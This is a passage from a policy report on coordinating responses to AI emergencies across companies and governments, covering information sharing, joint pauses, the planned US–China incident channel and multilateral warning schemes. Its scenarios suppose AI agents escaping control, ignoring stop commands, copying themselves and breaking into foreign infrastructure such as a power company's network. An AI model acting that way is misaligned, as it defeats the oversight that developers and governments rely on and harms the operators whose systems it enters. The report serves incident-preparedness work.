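A warning to a rival, like a report to a regulator, could become evidence against the company that sent it. The Forum cautions that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. Government forums do not always offer protection either. In July 2026 CISA created ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils where officials and infrastructure companies discuss threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says ANCHOR-CI's charter drops the liability protection that its predecessor offered.

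The best remedy is a limited-use rule, as with initial reports to regulators. It lets recipients use a warning to respond to the danger but not to punish the sender. Australia has such a rule for cyberattacks, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's November announcement on frontier AI did not address such protection. Only a statute can provide it in full, because a contract between developers cannot bind a regulator or an injured customer.

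Trade secrets are easier to protect. A developer can usually describe an attack and its fix without revealing how it built the model, and a contract can restrict what recipients do with the details. If a rival needs more, CAISI could study the sensitive material and pass on only what the rival must know. Export law also complicates sharing, because a technical warning might reach a rival's foreign engineers. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under both export and antitrust law.

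Companies also fear helping their rivals. Telling a competitor that a new model can design pathogens reveals that such a model can be built, and perhaps roughly how. A company that admits a security failure may lose customers to the company it warned. The usual remedies are to make sharing reciprocal and have a neutral office remove the sender's name, though with only six members the others can often guess who sent the warning. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk proposed having rival developers test one another's models before release. That could expose shared weaknesses early, but it would also give competitors a close look at an unfinished product. Government testers could look for the same weaknesses without giving competitors that access.

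### Nobody can order a joint pause

A voluntary pause depends on every company's consent. Suppose one developer stops and five rivals each have an 80% chance of agreeing to stop within a day. If they decide independently, there is only about a 33% chance that all five will agree. But they would watch one another, so an early pause might persuade the rest to stop, or a single refusal might lead the others to refuse. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not persuaded by the September calls for a slowdown, arguing that developers already had good reason to move at a safe pace.

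The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not solve this, because it appears to let the Secretary act only against a company whose technology was involved in a covered incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December that would let the government block dangerous models: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. An official with that power might be able to stop several companies' models with separate orders, if each model met the law's test.

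In March 2019, after two crashes abroad, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX that American airlines flew, without needing the airlines to agree with one another. Congress could similarly let an official impose a short hold on every model with the same proven weakness. Companies that obeyed separate orders would face little antitrust risk, because they would not have made an agreement. A hold would be harder to justify for a capability that a rival has not yet reached, because the rival's model would have no proven fault.

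### Could rivals share a command?

The table applies the conditions of unified command, and the need for a common picture of events, to a case in which three rival developers discover the same flaw, which lets agents escape.

| Condition | Repairing the flaw | Pausing all three models |
|---|---|---|
| Joint objectives | A contract can set them: stop escapes, test a fix, warn customers | Needs a statute or a government-approved agreement |
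| One plan | A contract can assign tasks, such as who calls the cloud hosts | Needs the same, because the plan would limit output |
| Each body keeps its authority | Met already | Fails, because any company can leave |
| Common picture | A contract covers technical facts; protecting the sender from lawsuits needs a statute | Needs the same, plus proof that the others have stopped |

A contract can therefore support a joint repair. It could name a representative from each company who can take a service offline without first calling the chief executive, in line with Shell's rule that representatives must be able to commit resources. It could also specify how engineers share a timeline and a list of affected machines without passing on customers' private data.

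The condition on authority causes the most trouble. A fire service that keeps its own authority also keeps a legal duty to fight the fire, but a developer mostly has authority over its own property and may leave when staying becomes expensive. A contract could set a penalty for leaving, but a court would take too long to enforce it and might refuse altogether to enforce an agreement to limit output. A unified command made up only of companies therefore fails when it has to decide whether to pause.

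The American system for oil spills puts a federal coordinator in the command. The company takes part, but the coordinator can direct the response if they disagree. An AI command would need an official with similar power, which only Congress can give. It would also need a way to check compliance, since no company wants to stay offline while a rival secretly carries on training. Outside evaluators already working at the developers could confirm that each company had stopped.

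### A government cell or an industry cell

An industry-run cell could start work sooner because the Forum already has contracts. The Forum also connects the engineers who build the safeguards, and they would probably speak more freely without a regulator listening. Other industries are also organising their own crisis planning. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes an alliance whose main goal is to change how the US prepares for a major cyber crisis.

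Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, says the authority would write rules for reporting incidents, but that its first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. A standards body could make companies' reports easier to compare, but another organization would have to take emergency calls at all hours.

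A government-run cell could include every developer, including those outside the Forum. It could use intelligence about a thief, alert hospitals and power companies, and, with the right statute, order a company to stop. Having officials present would also make it harder for companies to use a safety meeting to form a cartel. Gold Eagle suggests that government and company engineers can work as one team.

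In the United States, however, it is unclear who would run such a cell. CISA has the contacts, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the agency is not part of the Super Intelligence Force and that experts think the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covers a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for AI companies, which would at least give developers a clear contact.

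The better arrangement is for companies to run the technical exchange with a government official on the line from the first call. Developers could agree to this by contract now and let SpaceXAI and others sign without joining the Forum. Each would keep an engineer on duty and warn the others within, say, four hours of discovering a theft of weights, an escaped agent or a flaw that others probably share. The official would take command, using whatever powers the law provides, if a company refused a step the others thought necessary or if the response required several companies to pause.

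## Warning another government: the US–China incident channel

When an AI system does damage in another country, the government there may mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. An incident channel gives the country the system came from a chance to explain first. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. By December, neither had published what should trigger a warning, who would answer it or what the recipient should do next, and neither appears to have announced that the channel is open.

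*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives two examples of when the two governments might need one. In the first, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military would want to tell the Chinese military that nobody had ordered the weapon's actions. In the second, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced AI system that is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might want to call Washington, and the two governments might have only minutes to act together.

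A general could explain a lost drone to China by hotline, provided that China believed him, but he probably couldn't help trace a runaway AI model. For that, the caller needs to reach someone who understands AI systems and can act, for example by asking cloud hosts to search for copies of the model.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

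### The existing lines and their record

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines: the Beijing–Washington hotline, which dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, which dates from 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, reports that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the defence line when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in 2023.

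The best-known successful use of the US–China defence line came in 2020. American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise US attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. He allegedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack.

Five cases are few, but they suggest a pattern. In 2020 the Americans called to calm a Chinese fear. In the other four cases China was angry or embarrassed and showed it by refusing to talk. This is a bad sign for an AI channel, because an accident serious enough to need a call would probably make the victim angry too. The hotlines may have worked better than the public record suggests, since, as Ruhl notes, governments keep most crisis communications secret.

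The defence line is also slow. Elmgren and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice. An escaped agent copying itself every few minutes would have two days to spread before the two sides spoke.

### Three proposals for an AI line

Ruhl wants the United States and China to sign an agreement on AI incidents similar to the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. That agreement required each government to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could risk war. The two governments already had a hotline, which they set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his telegrams to a messenger and hope that he went straight to the Western Union office. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China could create a new line or commit to discussing AI incidents on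 their existing ones.

The two governments could quickly sign a promise to use the existing lines, but it would do nothing about the unanswered calls. Ruhl also suggests that each side could notify the other of major training runs. This is much less realistic, because President Trump is unlikely to give China information that Washington no longer requires from its own developers.

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argue for a dedicated channel because they find the existing lines inadequate. Besides the 48-hour delay, the people on those lines may be unable to explain an AI incident or judge how serious it is, the two governments share no definitions or procedures for one, and either side can stop answering for political reasons.

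The proposed channel is narrow and voluntary, and would link civilian agencies. The State Department could lead for the United States, with support from CAISI's testers. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with other governments. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it to political leaders. Officials would use the channel for routine exchanges between emergencies to get to know each other and check that the equipment works.

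The proposal deals well with speed and expertise, but less well with resilience. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military channels are more exposed to political shocks. But the Beijing–Washington hotline is not a military line, and calls on it still went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. Chinese leaders were angry about the bombing of their embassy in 1999, and having a different agency host the line would not have changed that.

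Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also from IAPS, mainly recommends a standing series of meetings. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials and people from industry. The groups would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards.

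| | Ruhl's hotline | Elmgren and Koh's channel | Godek and Elmgren's dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | New line, or a promise to use existing ones | New line between civilian agencies | Regular meetings with specialist subgroups |
| Incidents | Civilian and military AI | Accidents, misuse, theft by third parties and loss of control | Whatever the two sides define together |
| Military AI | Included | Left to other mechanisms if clearly hostile | Military cyber incidents included; existing defence channels for physical ones |
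| Between emergencies | Possible notice of training runs and new weapons | Routine technical exchanges | Talks on risks, rules and past incidents |

China also cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024. A dialogue that meets a few times a year can't deliver an urgent warning, but it can settle what counts as an incident and who should answer a call. The two IAPS proposals therefore work best together, and Elmgren and Koh suggest placing their channel inside or beside a government dialogue if one becomes permanent.

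### What the two governments agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip export controls out of it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's Commerce Ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held a first session of a new AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

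The White House published the result on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording differs in a few places:

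| | United States, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The difference in dates is trivial, but the difference in names could matter more. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Trump administration uses the term for all artificial intelligence, so for now the two versions cover the same systems. But an official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could later argue that a simple agent operating out of control in a hospital's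 network did not count as a super intelligence. The governments could prevent this by listing the kinds of system and event the channel covers.

Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that he described a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says the warnings would cover incidents involving the sender's own models. If the channel is limited to those incidents, it would cover an escaped American agent but not the third country's system in Ruhl's example. A week after the speech, EconoTimes noted that public statements still did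 not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, but the article does not mention the channel or the dialogue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the White House had not released its own account by the next day.

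That day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, a drone could malfunction, and someone would have to explain the malfunction to the other government.

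It is not publicly known whether the November session of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced afterwards that it happened. They may have met quietly. The next obvious chance to publish details is the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet there. Until the two governments confirm a contact point, an American official with an urgent warning should plan to try several routes at once: the old hotline, the embassies, and Bessent's contact with He.

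Bessent and He are both senior enough to reach their presidents, and they meet regularly about trade. But the AI dialogue is now part of the trade negotiations, so the channel could stop working if those talks collapsed. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Treasury does not test AI models, so Bessent would need CAISI or the developer to tell him what had happened.

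### What should trigger a warning?

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both research accidents and deliberate attacks that use AI.

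Elmgren and Koh propose a definition that falls between Triolo's trigger and Chan's. An incident would be a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. Harm need not have happened yet, which is right for a warning system. But if an American AI agent broke into one Chinese company and took nothing, the definition might not cover the break-in because it might not require a large-scale response, even though Chinese officials could easily mistake it for espionage.

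Triolo's trigger handles that case better because it depends on whose computers the agent has entered. It would also produce more calls, but a routine notice between technical staff takes little effort. The governments could start with such a notice and reserve calls to senior officials for incidents that threaten life, essential services or military systems. Sisson proposes that a warning reach the leaders quickly if an incident involves nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

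### One call, step by step

In the earlier example, an American developer's software-repair agent ignored a stop command and connected to outside computers. Suppose the developer discovers at 02:00 in Washington on Monday 7 December 2026 (15:00 in Beijing) that one of those computers belongs to an electricity company in Guangdong. None of the steps that follow has a public rule written for the channel, so the table gives the nearest equivalent for each.

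| Step | What would have to happen | Nearest public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer spots the Chinese address and tells the federal government | State duties to report some incidents; none to tell Washington |
| Verify | Government testers read the logs and confirm that the agent is still running | None; access depends on the company |
| Decide | An official judges the incident serious enough for a warning | The undefined phrase "serious incidents" |
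| Speak | An authorised official contacts a named counterpart | Bessent and He lead the dialogue; nobody is named for the channel |
| Inform | The official sends the facts that China needs | No published template |
| Acknowledge | A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and warns the power company | None |
| Respond | China blocks the agent, checks the American account and holds off retaliation | None |
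| Follow up | Each side sends updates, and both agree when the incident is over | None |

The power company could easily notice the intruding agent before the developer did, and a Chinese official might then call Washington first to ask whose it was. The American duty officer would have to find out in the middle of the night which of many companies owned the agent, without a general right to see their logs. A good procedure would let the officer reply "we do not know yet, and will call again in an hour" without first getting White House approval.

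The first message could be short. It should tell China:

- which network addresses the agent is using, so that the power company can block them
- when the agent made contact and what it was built to do
- whether it is still running and who is trying to stop it
- whether American officials have found any sign that a person directed it
- when the next message will come, and which engineer can answer questions

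The message should describe the evidence so far rather than give a flat denial. At 03:00 nobody could be sure that the agent had acted without instructions, because a criminal might have hijacked it. If Washington ruled out a hijacking and had to correct itself at noon, China would have good reason to doubt the next message.

Elmgren and Koh do not want officials to use the dedicated channel for attribution, meaning arguments over who was responsible, because these could quickly ruin a technical exchange. But "we did not order this" is also a statement about responsibility, and the one the recipient most wants to hear. A workable rule would let each side describe its own part in an incident and leave accusations against the other to diplomats.

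After the message arrives, China can help most by waiting. The two governments could agree in advance that the recipient will acknowledge a warning within 30 minutes and will not retaliate for a fixed period, perhaps six hours, as long as updates keep coming. The recipient could still defend its networks. Neither government is likely to make a firm promise of restraint, but officials could rehearse the waiting period as normal practice.

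The sender should also promise to try to stop the system. Under the 1971 nuclear agreement, the country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless. Elmgren and Koh's channel would only carry information and would create no enforceable duties. This makes it easier to agree on, but a warning is much less reassuring if the sender isn't trying to stop the system. An American official might be unable to promise success, because no federal law gives a general power to shut down a company's model.

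### Would the channel work in a crisis?

The most obvious reason to doubt the channel is that past calls have gone unanswered. Ruhl sees this as a reason to work harder at making a habit of talking, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. They exchanged test messages over their hotline every hour, so an operator was always there and a message was nothing unusual.

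Sending warnings as text would also help. The US–Soviet hotline began as a teleprinter link. A leader may refuse to answer a telephone during a dispute because answering is a political gesture. A written warning is useful even if the recipient never replies, because the power company in Guangdong can block the addresses while the Chinese government still refuses to speak to Washington. Elmgren and Koh's technical exchange suits this approach better than a call between leaders.

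Deception is harder to rule out. A government could attack another country's network and then call to say that an agent had escaped. The recipient can judge the call by whether it helps stop the agent. An attacker has little reason to hand over the addresses, passwords and programs its agent is using, since the victim could then shut the agent out, so a caller who apologizes without sharing them deserves less trust. Even a detailed warning doesn't prove good faith, because an attacker might sacrifice one agent to draw attention away from another.

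Any detail that makes a warning believable may also reveal a secret to a rival, such as what an American model can do or which safeguard failed. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. This seems manageable for an escaped agent, because the victim needs to know how the agent behaves and where it is, but doesn't need the model's weights or the developer's training methods.

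Warning China about stolen weights is riskier because it might start a race to get them. If the United States said that a criminal gang had taken a frontier model, Chinese intelligence would learn that a copy was available and perhaps where to look for it. American officials could first share what the model can do and how to defend against it, and identify the thief only if they needed China's help with an arrest. That would still hint at the theft, and some officials would reasonably prefer to say nothing for the first day.

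A government can only warn another about an incident it knows about. Triolo argues that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then set a threshold for telling each other. Without these, the channel could become a formality between two agencies with little information and no power over companies. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but want to start building the channel anyway, because AI is advancing quickly and the work will take time.

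They are right not to wait, although a channel that works only some of the time can make an accident look like an attack when no call comes. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They also believe that Washington would call within an hour after 80% of accidents, and would falsely report an accident after 10% of attacks. If a call comes, the probability of an accident rises to about 89%. If none comes, it falls to about 18%. If they instead expected Washington to call after only 20% of accidents and 5% of attacks, an hour without a call would lower the probability only to about 46%.

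A good record therefore makes a government's silence look more suspicious, even though a company might simply have told nobody. The governments can reduce this risk by stating clearly which companies must report to them and how soon. They should also treat a question from the victim as a normal use of the line, so that a Chinese official who sees an intruder asks about it before drawing conclusions.

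Elmgren and Koh also worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same accidents, and they see signs of this, such as the alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model caused among officials and experts in both countries. But shared fear may not last through a trade war. It would help if officials who don't negotiate tariffs kept the technical contacts running, whatever happens between Bessent and He.

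A channel between the United States and China also leaves out any third government that might need to act. Elmgren and Koh prefer a bilateral channel because the two countries lead in AI and because two parties can agree more easily than twenty. In Ruhl's stock market example, however, the laboratory is in a third country, and only that country's government could order the staff to switch the AI system off.

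## Coordinating many governments: notification and shared command

An AI emergency can easily involve more than two governments. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which records a meeting of 36 experts in London, points out that an incident in one country may involve a model from a second country running on computers in a third. As of December 2026, no worldwide agreement requires governments to warn one another of an AI emergency, and nobody could direct a response in every country where a system was running.

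Governments can share warnings and still decide alone what to do. They can also coordinate their actions, for example by switching off copies of a model at the same hour, with each government giving its own orders. Obeying a single commander would go further, because governments would have to let a foreign official direct their staff. Since 2024, scientists, think tanks and politicians have proposed several arrangements for sharing warnings and a few for coordinating action, but none that includes a commander.

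### Nuclear accidents: a duty to warn

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow admitted to an accident that evening. By September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

Under the convention, the country responsible for the reactor must give notice if radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It tells the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the warning on. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Details of the likely cause, the material released, the weather and any protective measures follow as they become available. Every member keeps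 a contact point open at all hours. The countries that receive a warning decide for themselves whether to ban milk or hand out iodine tablets.

An AI agreement could copy most of the rules for reporting nuclear accidents, especially the duty to warn before anyone is hurt, but it would need a different rule about whom to tell. Governments can use wind and rivers to predict which countries radioactive material may reach. An escaped AI agent or a stolen model could turn up anywhere, so the warning should go to every member. An AI incident would also be easier to conceal. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl itself, whereas a country that finds an AI agent in its power grid may be unable to tell where it came from.

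### Disease: a declaration by one official

The International Health Regulations give more power to an international official. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO can also follow up on reports from doctors or the press, and the government concerned must then give an initial reply within 24 hours.

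WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one for mpox although more committee members opposed the declaration than supported it.

With the declaration, the Director-General issues recommendations that governments can ignore and that lapse after three months unless renewed. A government that goes further, for example by turning away travellers, must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The declaration is still useful because it gives every government the same judgement at the same time, from someone whose own country is not at fault.

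The most useful part of the regulations for AI is the power to act on unofficial reports, because a developer and its government might both prefer to stay silent. The regulations have been less successful at protecting countries that report. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If a government reported an escaped AI agent, other countries might similarly block all AI products from its companies. Members of an AI agreement could promise to restrict only the affected model at first, unless they had evidence against other models.

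### The IDAIS call of September 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that their three-day meeting in Venice included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, also signed the resulting statement. A proposal with senior Chinese signatories is harder for Beijing to dismiss as a Western plan.

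IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then jointly write a global contingency plan. An international body would bring them together and make sure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including a register of models, disclosure rules and "tripwires". States that failed to comply could lose access to other members' markets.

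The order is sensible, because an international body can do little if its members have no one at home who can act on a warning. The tripwires are the weak point, since the statement does not define them or specify what governments must do when a model crosses one. It mentions red lines from an earlier IDAIS meeting in Beijing. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) lists these as systems that can replicate or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The red lines were meant to limit development, so an official would still need a separate rule for a stolen model that had crossed none of them.

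Market penalties are also better suited to making states join than to managing an emergency. A government might take months to withdraw market access from a country that failed to register a model. If the same country were slow to switch off an escaped agent, the threat would probably come too late.

### Chatham House's ready-made tools

Chatham House, a British international affairs think tank, argues that governments in a crisis usually activate existing arrangements. It therefore wants them to draft agreements in advance that settle the main obligations and leave some parts adjustable. Governments could then postpone arguments about enforcement and sovereignty until they decided to bring an agreement into force.

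Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it. But the amendment did not take effect until January 2019, and it built on an existing treaty with its own members and procedures, which AI lacks. A draft prepared in advance would help governments write better rules after an emergency, but it would do little in the first week unless they had already agreed to apply it provisionally.

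Existing institutions could act sooner. Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and several other financial centres. This could help if AI trading agents caused a crash, because the officials already know one another and both the United States and China are members. However, the FSB cannot order its members to act, and its current AI work is meant to guide financial firms' use of AI rather than to manage crises. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes 12 non-binding practices for banks and insurers.

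Chatham House also wants the UN's technology office to write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. The office could do this without a treaty, but governments would not have to share information with it. The most practical first step would be to keep a list of whom to call. More than 100 governments have already joined a UN directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents, and the UN could ask each of them to add someone who understands AI.

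The most ambitious of these ideas is to form rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes. The teams would diagnose the problem and help coordinate the response. The institutes already test models together, but The Future Society notes that they lack enforcement powers. A team could therefore advise a government to switch off a model, but the government would have to give the order.

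Even close allies can lose access to AI models. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access for safety tests, and lifted the block only in October 2026. An agreement on response teams should guarantee access during an emergency, even if a government has suspended routine testing.

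### The calls of autumn 2026

The breach at Hugging Face and other escapes brought more politicians into the discussion. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes its main proposal, that UN members explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Members would also share reports of serious incidents.

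Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed the call, from countries including Germany, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds.

A meeting is a reasonable response to a new capability, because members can prepare defences before anyone misuses it. The institution would also need to convene its members when one of them reported an incident, since someone could steal or lose control of an existing model without any model crossing a new threshold.

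Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, the board would evaluate models before release. This would help prevent emergencies, but Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, did not describe a role for the board in responding to them. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December he called the need urgent but would not confirm that the board would be created.

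Scientists have asked for something closer to an accident registry. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted secure channels that would also include technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure. Including operators would be useful because a power company can block an intruder faster than a foreign ministry can.

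On 13 October, 463 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter asking for an international body to standardise ways of containing AI models. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the recommendation that security incidents involving containment failures "must be reported to the body and eventually made public". The organisations that run the models would have to report these incidents, and would not need their governments' approval first. But the recommendations mention no deadline and do not require the body to alert other countries while an agent is still uncontained.

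Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he thinks the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures. Even if he is right, engineers at other companies would want to know what failed. Countries exchange reports on aircraft accidents for much the same reason.

| Proposal | Who would join | What they would owe | What would set it in motion | How far it goes |
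|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS body | States, through national AI authorities | A model register, incident reports and contingency plans | Tripwires, not yet defined | Warnings and some coordination |
| Ready-made treaty | Any state that adopts it | Duties settled in the draft | A crisis or an agreed red line | Coordination, if the draft provides for it |
| Extended FSB | Its present members | Nothing legally binding | A financial shock involving AI | Coordination |
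| UN technology office | Potentially all UN members | Nothing, unless they agree to more | An incident that crosses borders | Warnings |
| Allied response teams | Allies' AI institutes | Experts and technical help | A crisis | Coordination |
| Finland–Norway institution | UN members | Shared incident reports; possibly verification | A capability threshold | Warnings and meetings |
| Canada's board | Not settled; Canada is consulting the G7 | Probably tests before release | A new model | Common testing |
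| Scientists' body | Organisations that develop, use or test the models | Reports of containment failures | A containment failure | Warnings, made public later |

### An incident in one EU country

The EU has more formal arrangements for notification and shared command than any other group of states. Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, the Antwerp port authority finds that an AI agent has escaped a customer's control and is corrupting the port's container records. The ports of Rotterdam and Hamburg use the same agent.

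Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, the port has 24 hours to send an early warning to the Belgian cyber authority. Belgium must then inform the other affected countries and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay. The Dutch and German authorities could therefore know by Tuesday, and probably sooner if someone in Antwerp phoned them.

The AI Office might hear about the incident later. The model's developer must report a serious incident to it, but corrupted records that the port can restore from a backup may not count as an irreversible disruption. NIS2 does not expressly require the Belgian cyber authority to tell the AI Office either. Someone would probably tell it, since it belongs to the same Commission department that handles cybersecurity policy, but an emergency plan should not depend on that.

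Under the AI Act, a national authority that finds that an AI system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond its borders. The company may have up to 15 working days to correct the system, and the authority can restrict it if the company does not. Other countries then have three months to object, and must restrict the system too if nobody does. This procedure works for a faulty product on sale across Europe, but it is too slow for an agent that could disrupt every large port in the EU within those 15 days.

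Separately, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model. The Commission must inform the AI Board, which has a representative from every member state, before it uses its powers to investigate. None of these rules requires the AI Office to warn all 27 member states within a fixed number of hours. The Commission could commit to such a deadline without a new law.

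No single body could direct the whole response. The Commission could restrict the underlying model throughout the EU market, which is the closest Europe has to a single order. National authorities would still control the police, the ports and most decisions about networks. Their cyber crisis officials coordinate through a network called EU-CyCLONe, which cannot give them orders.

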